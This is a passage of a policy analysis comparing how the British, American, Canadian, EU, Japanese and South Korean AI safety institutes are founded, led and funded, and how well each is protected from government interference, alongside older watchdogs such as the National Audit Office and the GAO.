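The Korean institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory. Unlike the safety institute, ETRI has its own legal personality under the law on government-funded research institutes. The National Research Council of Science and Technology, under the science ministry, oversees ETRI and other laboratories.

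This gives the researchers more distance from the minister than their British or American counterparts have. They work for ETRI, a research organisation, and the minister would normally have to go through its management to change a project or move a member of staff. This may protect them quite well in everyday matters.

Being part of ETRI would protect the institute less in a serious dispute. Any scientific freedom ETRI has belongs to the laboratory, not the institute, and ETRI's managers have other programmes to consider. If the institute annoyed the ministry, they might decide that one small unit was not worth a quarrel with the laboratory's main sponsor. The minister could also bypass them, since Article 12 lets the minister, not ETRI, decide whether there is an institute.

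The institute also helps make the policies that a monitor would have to judge. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy* lists "national security risk response" and policy work with a subcommittee of the National AI Committee as part of its work. The president of South Korea chairs that committee, which the January amendment renamed and strengthened. The institute's *Vision & Mission* includes support for Korean AI companies among its purposes. These are reasonable tasks for a national centre of expertise, but they would make it awkward for the institute to report that the president's own AI strategy had concentrated too much power in his office.

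### Japan's AI act leaves the institute out

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, more than a year before the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Government of Japan, 2025), often called the AI Promotion Act. Neither the institute nor the agency that hosts it appears in the act's 28 articles or supplementary provisions.

Several articles of the act describe work that the institute does or could do. Under Article 13, the national government is to draw up guidelines for the appropriate development and use of AI. Article 16 requires it to analyse cases in which improper use of AI has infringed citizens' rights, and to advise researchers, businesses and others based on its findings. The institute expects to give technical support for investigations under Article 16, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status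 Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). But the act gives both tasks to "the national government", so ministers could lawfully assign the technical work to another body.

The act creates one new body, the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters. The prime minister chairs it, and all the other ministers are members. It drafts the national AI plan and coordinates policy. It may also ask other public bodies, including incorporated administrative agencies such as the institute's host, for documents, explanations and other help. Article 4 requires the national government to promote the active use of AI in its own administration, but the act gives the AI safety institute no statutory footing.

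The institute does appear in the AI plan that the cabinet approved in December 2025. The plan calls for fundamentally strengthening the institute, including roughly doubling its staff immediately. The institute had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026. This is strong political support, and in the short run it may help the institute more than being named in a statute would. But a later cabinet could drop the institute from the plan by the same procedure, without a vote in the Diet.

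### What a Japanese minister can direct

According to a presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025), its secretariat is housed in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which is under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the Digital Agency. IPA has its own legal personality and a basis in statute. The institute has neither and relies on IPA's position, much as the US centre relies on NIST's.

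A general 1999 law governs incorporated administrative agencies such as IPA. It requires the government to give due consideration to their operational autonomy, but gives the responsible minister control over their direction. For an agency of IPA's type, the minister sets objectives for a period of three to five years, approves the agency's plan for meeting them and assesses its performance every year. Towards the end of each period, the minister reviews whether the agency's activities need to continue.

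Between these stages the minister has less power. He may order an agency of this type to correct unlawful conduct, or operations so badly run that they would clearly harm the public interest. A minister would struggle to use this power to make IPA withdraw an accurate but embarrassing report on AI. He could, however, wait and leave AI safety out of the next set of objectives.

### Directives from thirteen offices

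IPA's autonomy matters less than it might, because the institute receives its policy direction from a separate inter-ministerial structure. The Cabinet Office leads a Council of AISI, made up of twelve ministries and agencies with an interest in AI and five research and technology organisations. The council reviews government policy on AI safety, and the institute reports its plans and results to it. The institute's executive director chairs a steering committee that assesses individual projects.

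The institute states openly in its status report that the Cabinet Office and the ministries provide it with "government policies and directives", and that it carries out its studies on that basis. It presents this closeness as a strength because a body that works as part of a government agency can promote national policy directly. This is a fair argument for a body that writes AI safety guides for businesses.

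The council's membership would be a serious problem for a monitor of government AI power. The council includes the National Police Agency, the Ministry of Defense and the National Security Secretariat, which serves the prime minister. These bodies would help set the monitor's instructions, and they are among the first it would want to examine.

Having many supervisors does not seem to have given the institute more freedom, even if it prevents any single ministry from controlling it. The institute, which calls itself a "virtual organization", reports that its many layers of governance make it difficult to respond quickly and flexibly. Many members of its secretariat are also on secondment from ministries and companies. If they expect to return, they have a personal reason to avoid offending those employers, whatever the law provides.

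### The six bodies compared

All six institutes began with a decision by the executive. In the EU and South Korea, the legislature later passed a law that mentioned the existing body, which may help explain why neither law has much detail on how the body should be governed. The AI Act protects the tasks most firmly, and Article 12 of the Korean law most clearly recognises an institute as such. None of the six has a legal guarantee of independence from the government or executive that runs it.

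| Body | Founding act | Own legal personality | Parent | Who can abolish it | Legal guarantee of independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Prime minister's announcement, November 2023 | No | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026; Cabinet Office since then | The prime minister or the responsible minister | None |
| The US centre | Biden administration's announcement, November 2023 | No | NIST, part of the Commerce Department | The president or the commerce secretary | None |
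| The Canadian institute | Government announcement, November 2024 | No | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | The cabinet or the responsible minister | None |
| AI Office (EU) | Commission Decision, January 2024; the AI Act later gave it tasks | No | DG CNECT, part of the European Commission | The Commission can reorganise it; only Parliament and the Council can remove its tasks | None against the Commission; the Treaties protect the Commission from member states |
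| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | Government decision, February 2024 | No, but IPA has it | IPA, under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency | The government, without a vote in the Diet | None for the institute; a general law protects some of IPA's operational autonomy |
| AI Safety Institute (South Korea) | Government decision, November 2024; Article 12 of the AI Basic Act later recognised it | No, but ETRI has it | ETRI, under the science ministry | The science minister, because Article 12 makes the institute optional | None |

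## Who appoints and removes the head

No law protects the six institutes from their own governments, so a government that dislikes an institute's head can usually replace or reassign that person. The US centre lost two directors between April and July 2026 and still had no permanent director in November.

### Two American directors in three months

The centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, a year after her appointment, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. It replaced him within days with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

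The department has said very little about this on the record. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes a spokesman who called Fall "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. An unnamed official thanked Burns and told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

Anonymous sources give conflicting accounts of what happened to Burns. Mitchell's sources told her that he was still being onboarded when the department chose Fall. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, and the Associated Press also describes a firing. Burns had no tenure protection in either case, but the difference would matter under a tenure rule, which normally protects only someone who has taken office.

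The reported motive also rests on anonymous sources. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a legal battle with the company, which had told the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If the Post was right, the White House rejected a director over his ties to a company that had refused the government certain uses of AI. A body monitoring government AI power would need a head free to question those same uses. Burns would also have been testing his recent employer's models, which was a legitimate reason to hesitate, but no official gave that reason publicly.

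Fall's departure is better documented, though not the reason for it. The department confirmed his resignation on 20 July without explaining it, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). An unnamed Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, which the department had not mentioned in April. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked the commerce secretary in August to justify both departures. In his letter, Khanna (2026) wrote that public reporting showed the White House had ousted both men. But the Transformer article he cites describes only Burns's removal, so the evidence that anyone forced Fall out is weak.

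Arvind Raman, the acting head, had been director of NIST for only three weeks when he also took on the centre. In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In October CNA relayed a report, sourced to an unnamed senior Commerce official, that the commerce secretary had six months earlier invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. If the report is accurate, the White House gained a share in running the centre at about the time Burns lost the job. A long vacancy makes this kind of arrangement easier, because an acting head with a whole agency to run has less time and reason to defend one small centre.

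### How the other five institutes get their heads

The heads of the other five institutes have no statutory term of office either. Ministers appoint the chair of the British institute, while its director is a civil servant. According to Transformer, the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as interim director in September 2025. That experience is valuable for testing dangerous models, but it would be awkward for the head of a body that had to monitor how GCHQ used them.

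In Canada, the head of the institute's central office is a public servant in the innovation department, which can normally move its staff to other posts. The European Commission appoints the head of the AI Office from among its senior officials. The Commission can transfer these officials, and the EU's Staff Regulations allow it to retire a senior manager early "in the interests of the service", without alleging misconduct.

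The heads of the Japanese and South Korean institutes work inside host organisations, so ministers' influence is less direct. Japan's economy minister appoints the chief of IPA, which hosts the Japanese institute. South Korea's National Research Council of Science and Technology appoints the president of ETRI, which hosts the Korean one.

Most heads of these institutes have some protection against losing their livelihood. Their position as head is much less secure, because a government can move a civil servant to other work on the same salary and call it routine.

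### What a tenure rule has to settle

A good tenure rule should also cover how the head is chosen, because a government that can choose alone can pick someone it will never need to dismiss. Legislatures can give the opposition, a committee or a panel of judges a say in the choice. At Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, for example, the prime minister nominates the members, but they elect their own chair. In 2020 Boris Johnson's government wanted Chris Grayling as chair, but the members elected another Conservative, Julian Lewis. He kept the chair even after the party suspended him from its parliamentary group.

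The head's term should be longer than the electoral cycle. A British Parliament lasts up to five years and a US presidential term lasts four, so a head with a ten-year term will probably report on at least one government that did not appoint her. But a long term achieves little without a limit on removal. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but the president can end it at will, and Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, in the fourth year of Comey's term.

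A renewable term gives the appointing government leverage over the head even if it cannot dismiss her. Suppose a monitor's head has a five-year term and completes a damaging report on the government's use of AI in the fourth year. The government would have to give reasons for dismissing her, and perhaps defend them in court, but it could usually decline to renew her term without explanation, leaving her little to challenge. She knows this while writing the report. With a single, non-renewable term, the government has no decision to make about renewal.

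A single term has drawbacks too. The body loses an experienced head, and a head who cannot be reappointed may start looking for her next job, perhaps with the government or one of its AI suppliers. The term has to be long enough to attract good candidates, and the law should restrict the jobs a former head can take. Renewal is less of a problem for people at the end of their careers. The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner has a renewable term of only three years, but a retired senior judge needs another appointment less than a 40-year-old researcher does.

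The rule must also specify the grounds for removing the head and who decides whether those grounds exist. American statutes often use the phrase "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A president who needs a cause to remove an official can search for one. Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, on the ground that she may have made false statements on mortgage agreements, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. A stronger rule would require a hearing and keep the head in office until a court had ruled.

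Finally, the law should name a stand-in for the head, preferably from the body's own staff. Otherwise the government can leave the post empty or install an outsider for as long as it likes. A US law on vacancies usually limits acting service to 210 days, but only in posts that need Senate confirmation. The AI centre's directorship does not need it, so that law sets no deadline for replacing Fall.

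### The terms of the older watchdogs

The eight older watchdogs have very different tenure rules.

| Watchdog | Who chooses the head or members | Term | Renewable? | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Audit Office (Comptroller and Auditor General) | The prime minister proposes, with the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee; the House of Commons votes | 10 years | No | The monarch, at the request of both Houses of Parliament |
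| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | The prime minister, on the joint recommendation of the Lord Chancellor and three senior judges | 3 years | Yes | The prime minister, with the approval of both Houses, or alone in cases such as bankruptcy or imprisonment |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | The prime minister nominates members after consulting the opposition leader; each House appoints its own | Until the next election | Yes | The House that appointed the member |
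| US Government Accountability Office (Comptroller General) | The president, after a congressional commission recommends names; the Senate confirms | 15 years | No | Congress, by impeachment or by joint resolution for listed causes |
| US inspectors general in the main departments | The president; the Senate confirms | None | – | The president, after 30 days' notice to Congress with reasons |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The president; the Senate confirms | 6 years | Yes | The founding act has no rule on removal |
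| US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | The president; the Senate confirms | 5 years | Yes | The president, at will since 2020 |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | The European Parliament and the Council, from a Commission shortlist | 5 years | Once | The EU's Court of Justice, for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the post |

The two national auditors have the strongest protection against a government that wants a more compliant head. In Britain, the prime minister can choose an auditor only with the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, who by convention comes from the opposition. The British act lists no grounds for removal, so it has no for-cause rule in the strict sense. But removal requires a vote in the House of Lords as well as the Commons, and governments seldom have a majority in the Lords.

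The US Comptroller General has a longer term, and the law lists the grounds for removal, which include permanent disability, neglect of duty and serious crime. Congress can remove the Comptroller General on these grounds by joint resolution, after giving notice and a hearing. The resolution needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, so neither branch can easily act alone. Congress has never removed a Comptroller General.

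The main weakness of the American arrangement is that the president can delay the appointment. The president may ask the congressional commission for more names and does not have to nominate anyone quickly. When Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, Orice Williams Brown, an official from his office, became acting head. Dodaro had also been acting head for more than two years after the previous Comptroller General resigned in 2008. Both times, someone from inside the office kept it running without having been chosen by the president, but an acting head lacks the security of a 15-year term.

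The European Data Protection Supervisor has the best removal procedure of the three for a monitor of government, because the Commission can only ask a court to dismiss him. The appointment procedure protects his independence less, because the Commission, which he supervises, draws up the shortlist, and he can seek a second term. In March 2024 the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection law. His term ended that December, and in the contest that followed, the member states backed him, while the European Parliament's civil liberties committee preferred Bruno Gencarelli, a Commission official.

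The Commission had put Wiewiórowski on the shortlist, so this does not show that it punished him. But he had to rule on the Commission's conduct in the same year that it helped decide whether he could stay. The disagreement did not leave the office empty, because the rules keep a supervisor in post until a successor arrives.

### Dismissals that reached the courts

In January 2025 Trump tested two weaker sets of rules within days of each other. On the 24th he dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he had given neither. Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them because he could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

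A notice rule can therefore force a president to explain a removal, but it cannot prevent the removal. Thirty days' notice could still give the head of a monitoring body time to finish a report or brief the legislature, as long as the government could not suspend her in the meantime.

On 27 January Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. This left one Republican member. The board needs three members for a quorum, so it could no longer open new investigations or adopt official reports, although Congress had not changed its powers or budget.

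The members had six-year terms, but the board's founding act did not make clear whether the president could dismiss them early. Under a 2004 law they served at the president's pleasure. Congress removed those words in 2007, when it made the board an independent agency, but did not add a rule limiting dismissal to cause. Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Ed Felten, sued, and Judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favour in May 2025. He inferred the protection from the board's purpose, reasoning that it could hardly oversee the president's counter-terrorism programmes if the president could dismiss its members at will. On 1 July an appeals court suspended the ruling while the government appealed, which kept both men out of office. An express rule would have avoided the dispute over what Congress meant, although the government would still have challenged the rule under the Constitution.

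Hungary ended its data protection commissioner's term early by abolishing his office. Parliament had elected András Jóri to the post in 2008 for six years. A new constitution replaced the commissioner with a data protection authority from January 2012, when Jóri had almost three years left. The government did not let him lead the new authority. Attila Péterfalvi became its head instead, with a nine-year term.

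The European Commission took Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled against the government in April 2014 in case C-288/12. Hungary argued that it was reorganising the institution. The Court accepted that a member state may do this, but held that it must let the office-holder complete his term, for example through transitional rules. As in its 2010 judgment against Germany, the Court was concerned that a regulator might comply with the government's wishes before being asked, in this case because he feared losing his post early.

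A for-cause rule alone would not have protected Jóri, since nobody accused him of anything. A tenure rule for a monitor therefore needs to cover mergers, replacements and name changes as well as dismissal. It also needs a quick remedy, because the Court ruled more than two years after Jóri had left, when only months of his original term remained, and Péterfalvi went on to complete his own term.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

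The US Congress has less freedom to write such rules than Britain's Parliament or the EU's legislature, because the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution lets the president dismiss most officials who exercise executive power. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent for the president to remove a postmaster. It made an exception in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), upholding a for-cause rule for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and reasoning that the commission's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial".

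In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court upheld removal protection for an independent counsel who investigated senior officials. It treated her as an inferior officer, meaning an official who answers to someone below the president. The justices became more sceptical from 2010 onwards. *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) struck down the rule that the president could remove the bureau's director only for cause, because the director ran the bureau alone and had wide powers over private companies. By then the Court recognised only two exceptions to the president's removal power, one for expert boards with several members and no substantial executive power, and one for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking role.

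On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*, ending *Humphrey's Executor* as precedent. Trump had dismissed two Democratic members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. According to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*, their dismissal letters called their continued service "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", which is not a ground for removal listed in the FTC's statute.

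The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one president, so anyone who exercises part of it must answer to him, and he can hold them to account only if he can dismiss them. The majority said the FTC exercises executive power because it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues in the name of the United States. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that the founders disagreed about it, and she predicted "chaos" in the lower courts.

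On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the for-cause rule for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new monitor of government AI power could hardly claim a similar history.

### What remains possible for an American monitor

*Slaughter* does not directly decide whether Congress could protect a monitor that only investigates and reports. The majority declined to define the limits of executive power, but said that an agency exercises such power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. A monitor that studied government departments and published its findings would not be doing that. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts also acknowledged that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come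 with executive power".

But the examples Roberts gave were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, not an advisory body inside the executive branch. The Court also overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the source of the exception for expert boards without substantial executive power. The government could also argue that supervising the president's own departments is executive work. Congress could still write a for-cause rule for such a monitor, but nobody could be confident it would survive in court. The rule would be harder to defend if Congress also let the monitor fine AI contractors or sue them for documents.

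A second possibility is to make the head an inferior officer, appointed by the commerce secretary, whom the secretary could not dismiss without cause. A president who wanted to remove her would then have to pressure the secretary or replace him. In 1973 Richard Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general both resigned rather than dismiss the Watergate special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, but the next official in line dismissed him. This kind of protection may therefore only delay a dismissal and draw attention to it. Even that is uncertain after *Slaughter*, because the Court left open whether the president may remove inferior officers directly, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

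Congress also keeps control over procedure. It can require Senate confirmation, a quorum or a supermajority vote before an agency acts. These requirements suit a regulator that a president wants to use, since they can stop it from acting on his orders, but they may harm a monitor that he wants to keep quiet. The dismissals at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board worked partly because of its quorum rule, and a Senate friendly to the president could do the same by refusing to confirm new members. Congress could reduce this danger by allowing a single remaining member, or the staff, to complete and issue reports.

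A monitor that belonged to Congress would largely avoid the problem in *Slaughter*. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the Comptroller General could not exercise executive power because Congress could remove him. That limit would hardly restrict a monitor whose job was to investigate and report.

Presidential appointment can expose an agency's head to dismissal even when the agency serves Congress. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, before her ten-year term ended. The president appoints the librarian, and the law on the post had no removal rule. The Comptroller General is covered by an explicit removal rule, which should make a similar dismissal much harder to defend, though no president has tested it.

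Congress could also leave the president out of the appointment. The leaders of the two chambers appoint the director of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, to a four-year term. Either chamber can remove the director by resolution. That removal rule would give too little protection to the head of a body that monitors government AI power, since the president's party often controls at least one chamber. A longer single term and a rule that both parties' leaders must agree to any dismissal would protect the head better.

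## Who controls the budget

An institute needs money for staff and computers even if the government cannot dismiss its head. All six institutes get this money from their own governments, usually as a share of a larger body's budget.

### What each institute receives

The US centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, and the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Transformer spreads that award over two years and estimates the centre's total funding for this year at about $15 million.

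Sources describe the award differently. Transformer calls it a loan. In *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), GSA, which runs the fund, calls it an investment. Representative Haley Stevens called it a "one-time grant" in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. The fund normally expects some repayment, though its board can relax the terms. The money runs out whichever description is right, and Stevens was asking for steady appropriations instead.

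Britain's institute has much more money than the American centre. The New York Times reported £360 million of government backing, and in October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Neither report gives the period the money covers. The New York Times compared its British total with a single year of American funding, $10 million. Transformer's comparison is more useful because it puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the centre's. If Transformer used $15 million as the centre's funding, the British institute receives a little under $90 million a year.

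Canada's institute began with C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The money came from a C$2.4 billion AI package.

The legal texts behind the other three bodies specify no funding amounts. The European Commission staffed the AI Office with officials who already worked in DG CNECT, and pays the Office's other staff and running costs from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. The Office therefore competes for money with DG CNECT's other work. The Japanese and South Korean institutes get their money through their hosts, IPA and ETRI respectively.

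| Body | Latest figure | Period | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | £360 million reported in total; a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | None given for either sum | The parent department's budget |
| The US centre | Up to $10 million, plus about $5 million from the Technology Modernization Fund | Fiscal 2026 | NIST's appropriation, and the fund's award of 2024 |
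| The Canadian institute | C$50 million | Five years, announced in November 2024 | The innovation department's budget |
| AI Office (EU) | No sum in the founding Decision | Yearly allocation | DG CNECT's staff and the Digital Europe Programme |
| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | No sum in the AI Promotion Act | Yearly budget | IPA |
| AI Safety Institute (South Korea) | No sum in the AI Basic Act | Yearly budget | ETRI |

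### How money reaches the American centre

An authorisation can specify a sum, but the Treasury can pay it only after Congress has also appropriated the money, usually in a separate act each year. A bill now before the House would authorise $20 million a year for the centre, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. If the bill passed and Congress still appropriated $10 million, the centre would get $10 million. Congress can also appropriate money without an authorisation, as it has done for the centre for three years.

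The budget process starts with the president's request. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress to cut NIST from $1,847 million to $854 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Congress often ignores such requests, and in 2026 it gave NIST far more than Trump had asked for. But the House's 2027 bill would also cut NIST's research programmes, by $119 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*.

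A late budget also does damage, because the stopgap laws that fill the gap normally hold agencies to the previous year's funding and bar them from starting new work. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the government was running on such a law, a continuing resolution due to expire on 11 December.

The appropriation act, as printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), gives NIST a single sum of $1,249,239,000 for research and does not mention the centre. The centre appears only in the explanatory statement, in which the appropriators set out how they expect agencies to spend the money. As quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the statement reserves "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research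 and "up to" $10 million for the centre, so the centre could receive less than $10 million. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress describe the $10 million as "allocated" to the centre, which makes the money sound more secure than it is.

The courts would probably not help the centre if NIST spent less on it. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service had ended a programme for disabled children and moved the money elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that an agency given a lump sum may do this, even if committee reports describe a different plan. Political pressure protects the centre better. According to Federal Budget IQ, the statement forbids agencies to cut any programme it lists without the appropriations committees' approval. A court would be unlikely to enforce that rule, but an agency that broke it would risk losing money in its next budget,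 which the same committees write.

Congress gave a stronger guarantee, in the same paragraph, to local projects chosen by its members. It reserved $405,331,366 of NIST's money for them, fixed the amount for each, and banned any transfer to other purposes. Their funding therefore has firmer legal protection than that of the federal government's main centre for testing AI.

After Congress approves funding, the White House budget office releases the money in instalments and can delay it. In October 2025 it held back funds from the council that supports federal inspectors general, and several inspectors' websites went offline. A president can also ask Congress to cancel money and withhold it for 45 days while Congress considers the request. In August 2025 Trump asked to cancel foreign aid funds so late that they would expire before the 45 days were up, and the Supreme Court let him keep withholding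 most of them. NIST's research money is less exposed to this tactic because it stays available until NIST spends it, but a delay would still hurt a small centre with salaries to pay.

NIST then divides the money it receives. Its research account grew in 2026, but only because of the local projects. Funding for its own laboratories fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). NIST protected a few priorities, including "critical and emerging technology", and spread the reduction over everything else. AI testing most likely counts as protected this year. NIST decides what to protect next year, under the commerce secretary's direction.

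### Multi-year promises elsewhere

British departments get multi-year settlements from the Treasury. The 2025 spending review set limits on their day-to-day spending until March 2029. This helps an institute plan, but the settlement is an agreement inside government that the Treasury can reopen. The House of Commons approves the money one year at a time through the estimates, which are formal requests for funds. The AI Security Institute has no estimate of its own, so the Cabinet Office decides how much of its budget the institute gets. The £120 million must go through the same process. It shows that closeness to ministers can help an institute get money, since ministers who fear cyber attacks have good reason to fund a body that looks for them.

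Canada's five-year figure is a similar promise. The government plans the money and Parliament approves it each year, including the part that reaches outside researchers through CIFAR. South Korea's constitution lets the National Assembly cut the government's budget, but not raise an item or add a new one without the government's consent. If the science ministry left the safety institute out of its budget, the Assembly would need that consent to put it back. Japan's institute gets its share through IPA, whose operating grant the government proposes and the Diet approves.

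### Two hostile reports

Suppose two British monitors each spend £30 million a year. In June, both report that ministers secretly bought an AI system to screen civil servants for political loyalty. One monitor is a team in a government department with a one-year budget. An act of Parliament guarantees the other at least £20 million a year for five years, paid directly from the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account, so that MPs don't have to approve it each year.

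The department can start cutting the first monitor's budget in July. It has to pay salaries and honour signed contracts, but it can freeze recruitment, refuse new contracts and spend the savings on something else. MPs may never notice, because the department's total budget stays the same. Over the winter it sets the monitor's allocation for the next financial year at £5 million, starting in April. By the following June the monitor has lost five-sixths of its income, and ministers can describe the cuts as an efficiency measure.

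The second monitor is safer, but only £20 million of its income is guaranteed. The department can legally withdraw the other £10 million, a third of the monitor's income, from April. It can also raise the monitor's rent or charge it more for shared computer systems, unless the act forbids this.

Ministers would need a new act to go below £20 million. A government with a firm majority could pass one within the year. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, but only for a month if the Speaker of the Commons certifies that a bill deals solely with public money. A bill that only cut the guarantee might well qualify. The guarantee therefore offers protection mainly because ministers would have to defend the bill in public while the report was still in the news.

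If the monitor publishes its report in the fifth year, the guarantee has at most twelve months left, and ministers can let it lapse. A rolling guarantee would avoid this, for instance by requiring each year's budget to fix the sum for the fifth year ahead.

Congress could cancel money it had already appropriated for an American monitor. It used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years in advance, to protect stations from political pressure over their programmes. In July 2025 it cancelled $1.1 billion of that money at Trump's request, by a simple majority in each chamber, and the corporation soon announced that it would close. Advance funding had helped for decades, but it did not protect the corporation from a president who opposed the broadcasters and a Congress willing to agree with him.

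### How the older watchdogs get their money

| Watchdog | Who proposes the sum | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| UK National Audit Office | The office, through a parliamentary commission | The House of Commons |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | The Home Office | The home secretary, after consulting the commissioner |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | The Cabinet Office | The government |
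| US Government Accountability Office | The office; the president must pass on its request unchanged | Congress |
| US inspectors general in the main departments | The president, who must also publish each inspector's own request | Congress |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The president | Congress |
| US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Its director | Its director, up to a legal cap; the Federal Reserve pays |
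| European Data Protection Supervisor | The supervisor; the Commission can put a different figure in the draft budget | The European Parliament and the Council |

The National Audit Office has the best arrangement of the eight for a body that examines ministers. It drafts its own estimate and sends it to the Public Accounts Commission, whose nine MPs include the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, usually an opposition MP, and only one minister, the Leader of the House of Commons. The commission considers the Treasury's advice, can change the estimate, and lays it before the Commons. A minister embarrassed by an audit therefore cannot cut the office's budget. The governing party can still supply most of the commission's members, and its MPs could vote the estimate down, but they would have to do so openly and against a body that works for MPs.

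The European Data Protection Supervisor has a separate section of the EU budget, so the Commission cannot spend the supervisor's money on one of its own directorates. However, each institution sends its estimate to the Commission, which compiles the draft budget and may enter a lower number. The Parliament and the Council can restore the difference, and if they fail to agree on a budget in time, spending normally continues month by month at the previous year's rate. But the supervisor has to argue for more money after the Commission, whose AI systems he oversees, has had a chance to propose less. The Commission's role is a bigger problem when the supervisor's work grows, as it did when the AI Act gave him new duties, because a separate section protects his existing budget but does not increase it.

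The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau should have been the hardest of these bodies to control through its budget. Its director decides how much it needs, up to a cap, and the Federal Reserve must pay. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. But in February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, told the Federal Reserve that he would request no money for the next quarter because the bureau already had more than $700 million. He also tried to dismiss most of the staff, which led to lengthy litigation.

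In July 2025 Congress lowered the cap on what the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve, from 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses to 6.5 per cent, adjusted for inflation. That November the Justice Department argued that the bureau could not draw any money while the Federal Reserve was making losses. A judge rejected this argument at the end of December, and in January 2026 Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, requested $145 million.

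Congress had designed the funding to protect the bureau from Congress, but had not planned for a director who did not want the money. Since 2020 the president had been able to replace the director at will, and so could cut off the funding by appointing someone who would not request it. A monitor's founding act could close this gap by making the transfer automatic, but it could not stop a later Congress from lowering the amount.

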